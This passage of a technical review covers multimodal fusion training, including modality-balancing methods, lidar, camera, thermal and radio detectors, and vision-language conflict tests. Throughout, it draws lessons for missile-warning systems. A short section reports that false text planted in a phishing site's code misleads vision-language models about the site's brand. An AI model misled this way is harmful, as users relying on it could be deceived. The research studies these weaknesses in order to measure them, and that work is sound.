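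Adam, a widely used optimizer, can also cancel much of the boost because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On a set of opinion videos, Vo and colleagues multiplied the audio encoder's gradients by an average of 1.48, but the encoder's weight updates grew by a factor of only 1.17. Developers who add such a method to a warning model would have to check that it changes the weights as intended.

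Vo and colleagues froze the encoders after training on CREMA-D, then trained new probes on them. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of the whole network. InfoReg, another balancing method, regulates how much information each encoder acquires during training, and AGM adjusts the gradients according to each modality's estimated contribution.

| Method | Whole network | Audio probe | Video probe |
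|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.59% | 58.66% | 46.13% |
| AGM | 57.42% | 55.32% | 17.72% |
| MMPareto | 65.51% | 60.03% | 52.63% |
| InfoReg | 67.72% | 60.83% | 57.98% |
| OGM-GE | 69.14% | 58.04% | 51.67% |
| OGM-GE with the boost | 71.45% | 57.85% | 55.54% |

InfoReg produced the best audio and video encoders, but its network was 3.7 points less accurate than OGM-GE with the boost, so better encoders don't guarantee a better combined answer. AGM is meant to prevent a network from neglecting an input, yet it left the video encoder's accuracy close to the 16.7 percent expected from guessing. The comparison may be unfair to AGM because the researchers used different encoders from the original ones, but it shows that a balancing method can fail to balance training.

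### The same method with different results

OGM-GE's benefit depends heavily on the setup. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Confidence Falls Short* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) also tested this kind of gradient slowing on CREMA-D.

| Test | Ordinary joint training | With gradient slowing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, three video frames per clip | 61.59% | 69.14% | 7.6 |
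| Vo and colleagues, one frame per clip | 60.30% | 62.47% | 2.2 |
| *Confidence Falls Short* | 63.61% | 66.12% | 2.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 70.83% | 71.14% | 0.3 |

The gains range from almost nothing to more than seven points on the same collection of clips. On VGGSound, a much larger collection of nearly 200,000 clips, *Confidence Falls Short* found that seven of 13 earlier balancing methods did worse than ordinary joint training. Extra layers can also account for some gains. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested networks on a set of opinion videos in *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep*. MMPareto raised accuracy from 82.55 to 82.79 percent, while adding a small network to transform the features before fusion, without any balancing, raised it to 82.98 percent.

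The most direct challenge is *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, September 2026), which compared six balancing methods on two sets of opinion videos, CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. All the networks had the same simple late-fusion design, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and averaged the results of five runs.

With audio and video from CMU-MOSI, ordinary joint training reached 54.93 percent accuracy, and all six balancing methods scored 1.2 to 7.6 points lower. With text and video, their results ranged from 0.85 points below ordinary training to 1.16 points above it. On CMU-MOSEI, no balancing method changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Training the encoders separately and then together beat every balancing method whenever text was one of the inputs.

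This is good evidence against using these methods by default, but not against balancing in general. The networks received precomputed features, so their encoders had less to learn than encoders for raw radar or infrared data would. Text may also deserve most of the weight in judging opinions. Vo and colleagues found that their method hardly improved the audio and video encoders on such data.

Kaffeza and colleagues argue that balancing methods confuse how quickly a network fits a modality with how much the modality helps on new data. They illustrate this with two artificial tasks, each with a fast-learning input and a slow one. In the first, the fast input was reliable, and test accuracy fell from 99.2 to 97.4 percent when OGM-GE suppressed it. In the second, the fast input predicted the answer perfectly in training but not in the test, while the slow input remained informative. Suppressing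 the fast input was appropriate here, but accuracy stayed at 10.1 percent when OGM-GE did so.

On a third task, the network had to combine both inputs to work out which one held the answer. Networks given only one input got about half the answers right. Ordinary fusion reached 88 percent accuracy, but adding OGM lowered it to 76 percent. Both inputs produced similar losses and gradients throughout training, so neither measure showed that the network needed the inputs together. Checking a radar track against an infrared plume has a similar structure to this task.

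Their results on real data support the argument less well. They froze the encoders and chose a single set of weights for combining the modalities. With text and video from CMU-MOSI, weights based on training losses gave 80.03 percent and weights chosen on held-out data gave 79.88, so the training losses were evidently good enough there. They also calculated that choosing the best weights separately for each clip could raise accuracy by 8.7 points when all three inputs were available. But that calculation used the correct answers to choose the weights, so a real system would probably gain much less.

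### Unequal confidence

Late fusion often averages the modalities' predictions, so a modality can dominate because its predictions are more confident. In September 2026, *Confidence Falls Short* traced part of the difference in confidence to the modalities themselves. The researchers compared the direction of weight change that reduces an encoder's errors with the direction that makes its predictions more certain. The two directions were positively aligned for audio but almost unrelated for video. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on audio or video alone, so competition between the modalities can't be its only cause.

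The MaxCR method trains each modality with its own loss and monitors how concentrated each modality's predictions are. When one modality's predictions are sufficiently more concentrated than the other's, it adds a penalty that lowers the highest probability in the more concentrated predictions and a reward that raises the highest probability in the less concentrated ones. At the end, it averages the two modalities' predictions.

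MaxCR reached 85.31 percent on CREMA-D, compared with 63.61 for ordinary joint training, and 86.51 percent on gestures, compared with 82.37. AUG, the best earlier method on CREMA-D, had reached 85.15, so MaxCR's lead there is negligible. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of audible human actions, MaxCR reached 75.22 percent, compared with 74.10 using the penalty alone, 74.45 using the reward alone, and 64.55 for ordinary joint training. The confidence adjustments may account for only part of the gain over joint training on Kinetics-Sounds, because MaxCR also replaces the shared loss with separate ones.

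The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 16 to 4 percentage points, so it didn't simply make the network overconfident. But the reward increases confidence in a modality's leading answer whether or not that answer is right. Low confidence is sometimes correct, as when a radar has only a few weak echoes. A warning model trained this way could turn an inconclusive radar reading into a firm one, which officers would be more likely to mistake for confirmation.

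### Whether balance is the right aim

Wu and colleagues treat imbalance as a training fault that can be repaired by correcting the learning speeds. Xiong and colleagues object that modalities differ in how much they can contribute. They argue that forcing equal contributions holds back the informative modality and pushes the weaker one to fit noise. Liu and colleagues start from a similar objection and describe asymmetric representation learning (ARL), which adjusts learning to each modality's variance and bias, much as inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to the less noisy sensor.

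Xiong and colleagues set their target with an "intrinsic information budget". They first train a classifier on each modality alone and calculate B, its average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They then convert these values into shares:

β_m = exp(B_m/τ) / Σ exp(B_k/τ)

The sum runs over all the modalities, and τ is 0.07 in the experiments. This small value magnifies differences in B, so if one modality had a B of 0.9 and the other 0.8, their shares would be 81 and 19 percent. For each new example, the method adjusts the shares according to how uncertain each modality's prediction is.

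The complete method reached 86.45 percent on CREMA-D, 15.6 points above ordinary joint training, though an earlier method, GGDM, reached 87.10. Replacing the budget with equal shares lowered the score by only 1.35 points on CREMA-D and about one point on each of two other datasets. Most of the improvement came from other parts of the method, including one that pulls the weaker modality's features toward typical features of the stronger one. For missile warning, that part has the same drawback as distillation.

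Confidence is also a doubtful measure of information. *Confidence Falls Short* found that audio predictions on CREMA-D were overconfident when wrong, and a budget based on average confidence would reward that overconfidence.

On CREMA-D, both sides have reason to want the model to use video more. In Xiong and colleagues' ordinary joint network, audio alone was right 61.96 percent of the time and video alone 38.58 percent. After training with their method, audio reached 68.53 percent and video 80.55 percent. Video was potentially the more informative input, so the ordinary network had favored audio because it learned audio faster, not because audio carried more information. Vo and colleagues supplied at most three frames per clip, and their video encoders stayed weaker than their audio encoders under every method. How much a modality should contribute therefore depends partly on how much of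 its data the designers supply.

The two aims are compatible if training helps each encoder learn what its sensor can provide and the network then weights their outputs by reliability. In practice, it is hard to tell an undertrained encoder from an uninformative sensor. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make this distinction during training and would amplify a modality that contained only noise.

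### Balanced encoders and the final decision

Wei and colleagues argue that balancing methods improve the encoders but don't correct how much the output depends on each modality. They tested a model trained with a separate loss for each modality by dropping each input in turn on CREMA-D. Audio scored 1.6 and video 0.4, where equal dependence would be 1 each. The ratio hardly changed when they added noise to the images.

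This shows that separate losses can leave a strong dependence on one input. The losses may still have had some effect, but the paper gives no matching measurement for a network trained without them. Wei and colleagues corrected the output directly by giving video 0.8 of the fusion weight and audio 0.2 when the images were clean. In a test with noise in half the examples, removing the correction lowered accuracy from 67.53 to 64.10 percent, so in that network, at least, some of the dependence on audio was unjustified.

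Even a model that weights both sensors equally can report an attack that one of them strongly contradicts. Suppose a model averages the outputs of its two branches, as Wu and colleagues' networks do, and reports an attack when the average exceeds 0.5. If the infrared branch gives a probability of 0.99 and the radar branch gives 0.05, the average is 0.52 and the model reports an attack. Whether a warning needs support from both sensors depends on the rule that combines the scores, and none of these methods trains a network to require that support.

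Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model handles cases where the sensors disagree. In Vo and colleagues' experiments on CREMA-D, accuracy typically varied by about 1.5 points between runs. If two sensors disagreed in 1 percent of a test set, a model could get all of those cases wrong and lose only one point, which would be hard to distinguish from that variation. A balancing method could also raise accuracy by several points by making better use of cases where the sensors agree, without changing any decision when they disagree.

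In the two most relevant experiments, a clue that had worked in training failed in the test. With Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the model usually followed the gray digits rather than the misleading colours, and accuracy doubled. OGM-GE correctly suppressed the misleading input in Kaffeza and colleagues' artificial data, but the reliable input still had no measurable effect on accuracy. Balancing can therefore let a neglected input change a decision, but developers would have to test directly whether it does, using cases in which the inputs conflict.

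## Detectors that fuse lidar, cameras, radar and infrared

Self-driving cars supply much of the public evidence on what trained fusion models do when a sensor fails or two sensors disagree. Most of the detectors below combine cameras with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to map nearby surfaces as a cloud of points. Lidar measures distance precisely, while cameras record colour and texture, and software has to estimate distance from their images. Systems that combine visible and thermal cameras, or radio receivers and video, are physically more similar to missile warning systems, but researchers have tested them on less data.

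### Driving detectors without lidar

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested three leading lidar-camera detectors under simulated faults that happen in real cars, such as a dirty lens, a loose mounting or a dead sensor. The table gives each detector's mean average precision on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects or makes fewer false detections.

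| Detector | All sensors | Front camera only, full lidar | All cameras, front half of lidar | All cameras, no lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 31.6 | 19.5 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 0 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 64.4 | 29.3 | 0 |

None of the three detected anything without lidar. A camera-only detector, DETR3D, scored 34.9 on the same drives, so the images contained enough information to find many of the objects. Yu and colleagues argue that a fusion detector that loses one sensor should do at least as well as a detector built for the other sensor alone, and all three fell far short of that.

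Both detectors scored zero without lidar, but they differed in how much they used their cameras. MVX-Net lost more accuracy without five of its cameras than without the rear half of its lidar view. It relied heavily on images and still couldn't work without lidar, so it came close to requiring both sensors. TransFusion lost only 2.5 points without the five cameras, so it was much more like a lidar-only detector. Its low reliance on cameras may have been partly justified, because adding them had improved its score on nuScenes' other main measure by only 1.5 points.

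Part of the failure comes from the detectors' design. PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to individual lidar points, so without points they have nothing to attach the features to, and better-balanced training couldn't fix that. TransFusion combines the two sensors' features at a later stage, but it also detected nothing without lidar.

A subtler test removed the lidar points from about half the objects and left the images unchanged. Lidar can lose objects this way on a wet day, when a black car may reflect too little laser light to register. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 34.6, and a lidar-only detector's fell from 56.8 to 28.4. Both scores dropped by about half, roughly as one would expect if TransFusion missed almost every object without lidar points, even those in plain view of a camera.

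Yu and colleagues then continued training MVX-Net on data with simulated faults. Its average score rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under lidar faults. The extra training made the detector less dependent on the camera, the weaker sensor, but did not reduce its dependence on lidar, the stronger one.

These results come from older detectors and shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Some newer designs, such as BEVFusion and GAFusion, compute a separate feature map from each sensor before merging the maps. Image features then don't have to be attached to lidar points, so the built-in cause of the failure should be gone. The later layers could still have learned to depend on lidar, and only a test without lidar would show whether they had.

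### Which sensor finds which object

*A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* notes that when a fusion model misses a pedestrian, engineers find it hard to tell whether sensor noise, the fusion step or poor features caused the error. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues avoided this problem by not looking inside fusion models. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes and labelled each real object by which of the two detectors had found it. The labelled set covers about 0.4 million objects from the nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI datasets.

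The labels show which sensor could find each object, and therefore how often one sensor could find an object that the other couldn't. They don't show which sensor a jointly trained network relies on. The table gives the percentages for the 187,544 nuScenes objects.

| | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
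| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 m | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 to 30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
| 30 to 50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

The camera alone found traffic cones almost six times as often as trucks. Small objects return few laser pulses, while large ones still return them at long range. In the other two datasets, the camera alone also found pedestrians more often than cars, at rates of 11.2 against 3.8 percent in KITTI and 14.8 against 5.1 percent in Waymo.

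Cao and colleagues' figures show that both the type of object and its distance affect which sensor does better. Lidar's lead over the camera grew from 3 points within 10 metres to 19 points at 30 to 50 metres, yet they conclude that object type is the deciding factor and distance is not. They also emphasize that camera-only detections peak at 10 to 30 metres, but the peak is less than one point higher than the rate at closer range.

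Lidar's lead also varied with direction. Averaged over locations, it was 7 points in front of the car and 20 points behind it, probably because the rear camera has a wider lens. The results for distance and direction come from nuScenes only, and all the percentages depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the camera-only rate for pedestrians was 6.4 percent instead of 13.7, though still higher than the rate for cars.

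With these two sensors, a rule that accepted an object if either detector found it would have found 68.8 percent of the objects. Requiring both detectors to find it would have lowered that to 37.8 percent, which is a very large drop. The study counted only real objects, so it can't show how many false detections the stricter rule would have removed.

Cao and colleagues also turned their results into a map of how reliable each sensor is at each location, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They added the map to four existing fusion detectors and briefly retrained the layers that combine the sensors. Average precision rose by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. GAFusion, which already adapted its weighting of the sensors the most, gained a negligible 0.1. Retraining alone accounted for 0.3 of BEVFusion's 1.1 points, and a random map lowered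 its score by 0.2.

This is fairly good evidence that joint training left BEVFusion, and probably TransFusion, with slightly wrong weights in some places. The small gains don't show that either detector underused a sensor, and the study didn't test for this by withholding a sensor's input.

### People without a heat signature

Pedestrian detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one are the clearest case of an infrared input determining the output. A thermal camera picks up body heat by day and night, while an ordinary camera is of little use in the dark. The standard training sets therefore contain daytime images, in which both cameras show the pedestrian, and night images, in which often only the thermal camera does. They contain no scenes in which only the ordinary camera shows the pedestrian.

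In such a training set, the rule "no heat, no person" always holds. In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) suspected that detectors had learned this rule and built a test set to check. They photographed eight volunteers at distances of up to 15 metres, with something blocking their body heat. Of the 1,000 image pairs, 737 show people behind glass, which thermal radiation can't penetrate. The other 263 show people in heat-insulating clothing, in 150 firefighting scenes and 113 scenes where the wearer plays a criminal hiding from a security camera. These 263 pairs also include people without such clothing, for comparison.

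The table gives average precision for three existing detectors and the corrected one Kim's team built. The first column of scores is for ordinary test images from the FLIR dataset, and the others are for the new images after training on each of three standard datasets.

| Detector | FLIR test images | New images, trained on FLIR | New images, trained on KAIST | New images, trained on CVC-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
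| Halfway Fusion | 75.85 | 13.21 | 36.95 | 8.80 |
| Cross-modality Fusion Transformer | 84.10 | 5.28 | 3.64 | 8.58 |
| Uncertainty-guided detector | 84.67 | 12.23 | 21.69 | 13.36 |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 87.80 | 57.09 | 70.44 | 34.96 |

The uncertainty-guided detector's score fell from 84.67 to 12.23, although the people were clearly visible in its ordinary camera images. The new images also differ from the training data in other ways, such as indoor settings and short distances, which probably explains some of the drop. These differences can't explain most of it, because the corrected detector, which is built on the uncertainty-guided one and was trained on the same biased data, scored 57.09.

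A detector that rejects a person with no heat signature may require evidence from both cameras, or it may rely on the thermal camera alone. Results at night help distinguish the two. On KAIST, the uncertainty-guided detector missed fewer pedestrians at night, when the ordinary camera shows little, than by day (a miss rate of 5.05 percent against 10.11), so it evidently didn't need support from the ordinary camera. Errors in the opposite conflict, where only the thermal image suggests a person, also point to reliance on infrared. *MSCoTDet* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors often mistake trees and fireplugs for pedestrians because their heat signatures look similar. The detectors had in effect learned from their training data to treat infrared as decisive, both for accepting a person and for rejecting one.

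### How the correction works

The Causal Mode Multiplexer has three branches. One scores the fused features, one the ordinary image alone and one the thermal image alone. For each class, "person" and "background", the detector combines the branch scores F, C and T as

S = log(σ(F) · σ(C) · σ(T))

where σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. It then checks whether the two single-camera branches agree:

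K = (c_person − c_background) · (t_person − t_background)

The values c and t are close to 1 for the class that a branch prefers and close to 0 for the other class. K is therefore about 1 when the cameras agree and about −1 when they disagree. If they agree, the detector uses S. If they disagree, it subtracts S_T, the score it would give if it had the thermal branch's output but only neutral values from the other two:

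S − max(0, −K) · S_T

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so this subtraction cancels the thermal branch's own contribution. The result then depends on the fused branch and the ordinary camera. For a firefighter in insulating clothing, the detector no longer counts the thermal branch's high score for "background". It applies the same rule during training and in use.

Subtracting the thermal effect conditionally worked much better than always subtracting it. When Kim and colleagues trained a detector normally on KAIST and then always subtracted the effect in use, it scored 57.05 on the new images, but its miss rate on ordinary KAIST images rose from 8.67 to 27.27 percent. Always subtracting it in training as well gave a score of 56.45 and a miss rate of 12.10 percent. The conditional version scored 70.44 with a miss rate of 8.54 percent, so it improved the conflict cases without making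 ordinary detection worse overall.

The correction did raise the miss rate on two groups of ordinary images, from 5.05 to 5.93 percent on KAIST night images and from 23.87 to 27.81 percent on CVC-14 daytime images. At night it cancels the better sensor's contribution, which helps explain the KAIST increase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the miss rate on CVC-14 night images fell from 11.08 to 7.71 percent.

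The method also depends on its designers knowing in advance which sensor the model relies on too heavily. The subtraction acts only on the thermal branch. If training had instead produced a detector that relied too heavily on the ordinary camera, cancelling the thermal branch's contribution whenever the two sensors disagreed would have made detection worse.

*MSCoTDet* starts with separately trained detectors for the ordinary and thermal cameras and takes the higher of their two scores for each candidate. The system can therefore report a person whom only the ordinary camera detects, but the paper acknowledges that relying on either camera alone can also raise the scores of false detections. To counter this, a language model produces another score from text descriptions of both images, and the system averages it with the first. Neither step requires both cameras to confirm a detection, which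 is probably the right choice for finding firefighters in smoke.

### Colour and depth in product inspection

Some factory inspection systems look for flaws in products by combining colour and depth images. Long, Ma and colleagues studied three such systems in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (August 2026). They reported that the colour and depth encoders learned at similar rates when trained alone. Early in joint training, however, one learned much faster than the other, even though the slower modality had performed well by itself.

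The study tracked learning by the average squared size of the gradients in each encoder and treated a larger value as a stronger influence on the model. This is a weak measure of reliance, because large gradients may mean that the model depends on an encoder or just that the encoder still has a lot to learn. The study didn't test the trained model with colour or depth removed, so its evidence for unequal learning is stronger than its evidence that the model neglects an input.

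Its blurring experiments are stronger evidence that early training matters. The table gives the image-level AUC, in percent, for two of the systems on MVTec 3D-AD, a dataset of scans of ten kinds of real objects. All the models also trained on sharp images.

| Blurred images | CFM | EasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Colour, at the start | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| Depth, at the start | 86.8 | 85.4 |
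| Both, at the start | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Both, at the start, then 200 extra epochs | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Both, later in training | 94.1 | 91.8 |

Two hundred more passes through sharp data recovered less than one point. This agrees with Kleinman and colleagues' findings on half-blurred photographs and extends them to two different kinds of sensor data. Starting with poor data in only one modality lowered performance by 7 to 10 points, even though the other modality's data had been sharp throughout.

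The proposed remedy penalizes changes to the leading encoder's weights while its gradients are growing quickly, and trains the two encoders to produce correlated features. The largest gain was 1.9 points on MVTec 3D-AD, for a system called IUF, and 1.1 points on a synthetic dataset. For EasyNet, the correlation step alone didn't change the image-level score. Slowing the leading encoder raised it from 92.6 to 93.3, and using both raised it to 93.8. For missile warning, training the encoders to agree has the same drawback as distillation.

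### Radar, radio and optical data

Radar works in darkness and bad weather, but its data are sparse and full of false echoes. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking*, add that the public datasets for combining radar with cameras are small and often poorly calibrated. They describe one vehicle detector in which the radar first finds a possible vehicle and passes its position and size to an image-processing program, which searches that part of the picture for an outline. The camera can check the radar's detections but can't add a vehicle that the radar missed. The designers chose this order rather than leaving it to training, and anyone can see it by reading the design.

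Research supported by the US Air Force comes closer to missile warning, though it combines video with passive radio receivers instead of infrared with radar. Passive receivers transmit nothing and pick up signals already in the area, including those from vehicles. In *Feature Level Sensor Fusion for Passive RF and EO Information Integration*, Vakil, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to count vehicles in simulated scenes from grayscale video and data from three receivers. The counts were correct 72 percent of the time with video alone, 83 percent with radio alone and 95 percent with the fused network.

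The 12-point gain over radio is a fairer comparison than the 23-point gain over video. The video network had learned to answer "no vehicle" when a car was hidden by trees or out of view, and the researchers marked those answers wrong because every scene contained a vehicle. Judged by what was visible in the picture, the network was right 91 percent of the time.

The radio data also contained a misleading clue. Each simulation had a fixed number of vehicles and used particular transmissions, such as a pure tone or a mix of 2G, 3G and 4G signals. A radio network could therefore reach 100 percent accuracy within four epochs by recognizing the transmissions, without learning anything about vehicles. Vakil and colleagues chose six simulations with varied signals to stop the fused network from ignoring the video. Radio accuracy then fell to 83 percent, but some of the clue may have remained. The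 researchers infer from their other experiments that fusion relied more on radio than on video, but they didn't test this by withholding or shuffling either input in the trained network.

The group next used data from real vehicles. *Multimodal Data Fusion Using Canonical Variates Analysis Confusion Matrix Fusion* (Blasch, Vakil and colleagues, 2021) used the Air Force's ESCAPE recordings, in which cameras, radio receivers and other sensors on a tower and on drones recorded vehicles moving around a test site. The table gives the classification scores for three vehicles in one scenario.

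| Method | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Radio only | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fused neural network | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Fused network with confusion matrices | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Correlation analysis with confusion matrices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain fused network did worse than video alone on two of the three vehicles, much as Wang and colleagues' networks did on Kinetics. Combining decisions worked better. A confusion matrix records how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class, and Bayes' rule uses two of them to combine the classifiers' answers z_A and z_B:

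p(o | z_A, z_B) ∝ p(z_A | o) · p(z_B | o) · p(o)

Here o is the true class, and the formula assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors.

Under this formula, a sensor can affect the probability of a target without ever being able to change the decision. Suppose the video classifier is right 80 percent of the time and the radio classifier 62 percent, whether or not a target is present, and a target is present half the time. If both report a target, the probability that one is present is 87 percent. If only video does, the probability is 71 percent. Radio therefore can't prevent a detection that video supports when the threshold is 50 percent, but it can when the threshold is 80 percent. The weights are correct in both cases, so radio's ability to withhold confirmation depends only on the threshold the designers choose.

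The same arithmetic casts doubt on the perfect scores. Combining two single decisions with these error rates can't give an accuracy above 80 percent, because the best rule is to follow the video whenever they disagree. The perfect scores must therefore come from additional information, such as repeated observations or the correlated features, or from overlap between the training and test data. Overlap is hard to dismiss because all four versions of the method that Blasch and colleagues tried scored 1.00 on every vehicle.

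Researchers have since studied what the radio data contribute. Blasch's team mentions parallel work in which explanation software ranked the radio features second to the video features in overall influence. *Finding Explanations in AI Fusion of Electro-Optical/Passive Radio-Frequency Data* applies an explanation algorithm to a fusion model for the ESCAPE recordings, and the thesis *Exploring the Impact of Explainable Heterogeneous Fusion Performance for Target Tracking* compares more than thirty fusion models and examines how each sensor affects them. Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2023) used a decision tree, whose rules a person can read, to combine the sensors at the last stage. An influence ranking is an average, so it can't show what a model does in the few cases where the radio contradicts the video.

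### How closely these systems resemble missile warning

| System | Data | Sensor quality | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and cameras | About 0.4 million labelled objects | Both good at close range, weaker at a distance | Synchronized |
| Visible and thermal cameras | About 3,600 to 7,600 training images per dataset | Thermal works day and night, visible mainly by day | Paired images |
| Colour and depth | Ten types of object per dataset | Each informative on its own | Paired images |
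| Radio and video | Six simulations and three field scenarios | Video much better than radio in the field | Aligned in time |
| Missile warning | Test launches and simulations, no large attack | Infrared detects only powered flight, radar only objects above its horizon | Radar follows infrared by minutes |

Driving is the least similar to missile warning in data volume. In nuScenes, 31 percent of the objects were found by one sensor and missed by the other, so a driving detector learns from a very large number of these conflicts. A warning model trained on simulated attacks would learn from such conflicts only if someone added them to the simulation. The pedestrian datasets are the closest match in this respect, because they contained no examples of one kind of conflict, and the detectors learned a rule that failed when that conflict occurred.

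Inspection systems, like missile warning systems, have to detect rare events. CFM, for example, learns from normal products how colour and depth features correspond. But a factory can produce thousands of normal items under fixed lighting, and an inspector can examine a suspected flaw afterwards.

Two sensors are not always equally reliable checks. In the radio and video recordings, the radio data were weak enough that a sound method would usually favor the video when the two disagreed. A modern warning radar gives far better data than those receivers, so this imbalance may not apply to missile warning.

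The biggest difference between these detectors and missile warning is timing. All the detectors expect both inputs at about the same moment, but in missile warning, radar data normally lag behind infrared. When Yu and colleagues repeated old lidar frames in half of the nuScenes data, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 33.4. Doing the same to the camera frames lowered it only to 65.9, so a delay did the most damage in the sensor that the detector relied on.

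Because of that delay, the lack of a radar echo is no evidence against an attack until a missile would have risen above the radar's horizon, after which it is strong evidence against one. A similar problem occurs on a smaller scale in the ESCAPE recordings, where a van disappears from the radar among the echoes of a building and a line of trees, then reappears on the other side. The recordings include infrared video and active radar as well as the video and passive radio that Blasch and colleagues used, so researchers could use them to test whether a trained model can distinguish a sensor that has no view from one that has a clear view and detects nothing.

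## Large multimodal models given conflicting inputs

A conflict test gives a model inputs that disagree, such as a photograph of a red car and a caption that calls it blue, and the model's answer shows which input it followed. Researchers have run many such tests on large multimodal models, which take in text together with images or sound and answer in text.

### Answering from the question alone

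In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a picture. Many networks built for this task in the 2010s scored well while making little use of the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, give the example of training data in which "two" is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many". A model can then answer many of these questions correctly without the picture.

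In 2017 Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a standard dataset by pairing questions with a second, similar picture that had a different answer. A model that used only the question's wording could get at most one of the two answers right, and existing models did markedly worse on the new version. The CSS model, a later example, also relies on the wording of yes/no questions.

### False descriptions of pictures

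Newer vision-language models can also follow text that contradicts the image. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Words or Vision*. For each of 1,000 questions about photographs, GPT-4o wrote a false description detailed enough to answer the question without the picture. The prompt warned the models that the text might be wrong. The last column of the table shows how often each model followed the text when the picture alone and the text alone had led it to different answers. It leaves out answers that matched neither.

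| Model | Accuracy without the description | Accuracy with the false description | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", a description that fits the smaller open models much better than it does Claude Sonnet. Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 16.8 percent of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when told to focus on the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) also found that, when asked to report only what the image or only what the caption contained, almost all the models tested became less accurate if the other input disagreed.

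The preference for text can be a security problem. In another of Deng and colleagues' tests, models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site's code can contain a false brand name. When the researchers added one, the accuracy of one model, Molmo-7B-D, fell from 87.4 to 41.4 percent.

Some studies measure attention instead, meaning how strongly a network's layers draw on each part of the input. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that one model's attention favored text most on the questions where the image was most useful, which suggests that the model was neglecting the image rather than favoring text for good reason. In models that recognize emotions from video, *Layer Roles Matter* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found attention concentrated on a dominant modality such as audio, so the favored modality isn't always text. Attention is weaker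 evidence than a conflict test because it doesn't show which input determined the answer.

### Strong evidence or heavy weighting

A model might follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text is clearer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations with 2,765 conflicts between a passage and an image. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages by varying amounts, then measured how four models' preferences changed. Their formula is

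s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, so it is positive when the model favors the text's answer. The model's preference given only the question is π. The text alone shifts that preference by e_T, and the image alone shifts it by e_V. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each shift counts when both inputs are present.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where they had degraded at most one input, then used them to predict the results with both degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variance in three models and 69 percent in the fourth. A rule that follows the more confident input explained only 45 to 61 percent, so the models were mostly blending the evidence rather than choosing one source.

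The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on clean inputs. Each figure is a ratio of text to image, so values above 1 favor the text.

| | Documents | Everyday photographs | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Weight | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Combined contribution | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.94 |

The model always gave images more weight, yet text contributed almost twice as much on real-world scenes. The passages stated their answers outright, while the model had to interpret the images. Barua and colleagues argue that much of the reported reliance on text could have the same cause.

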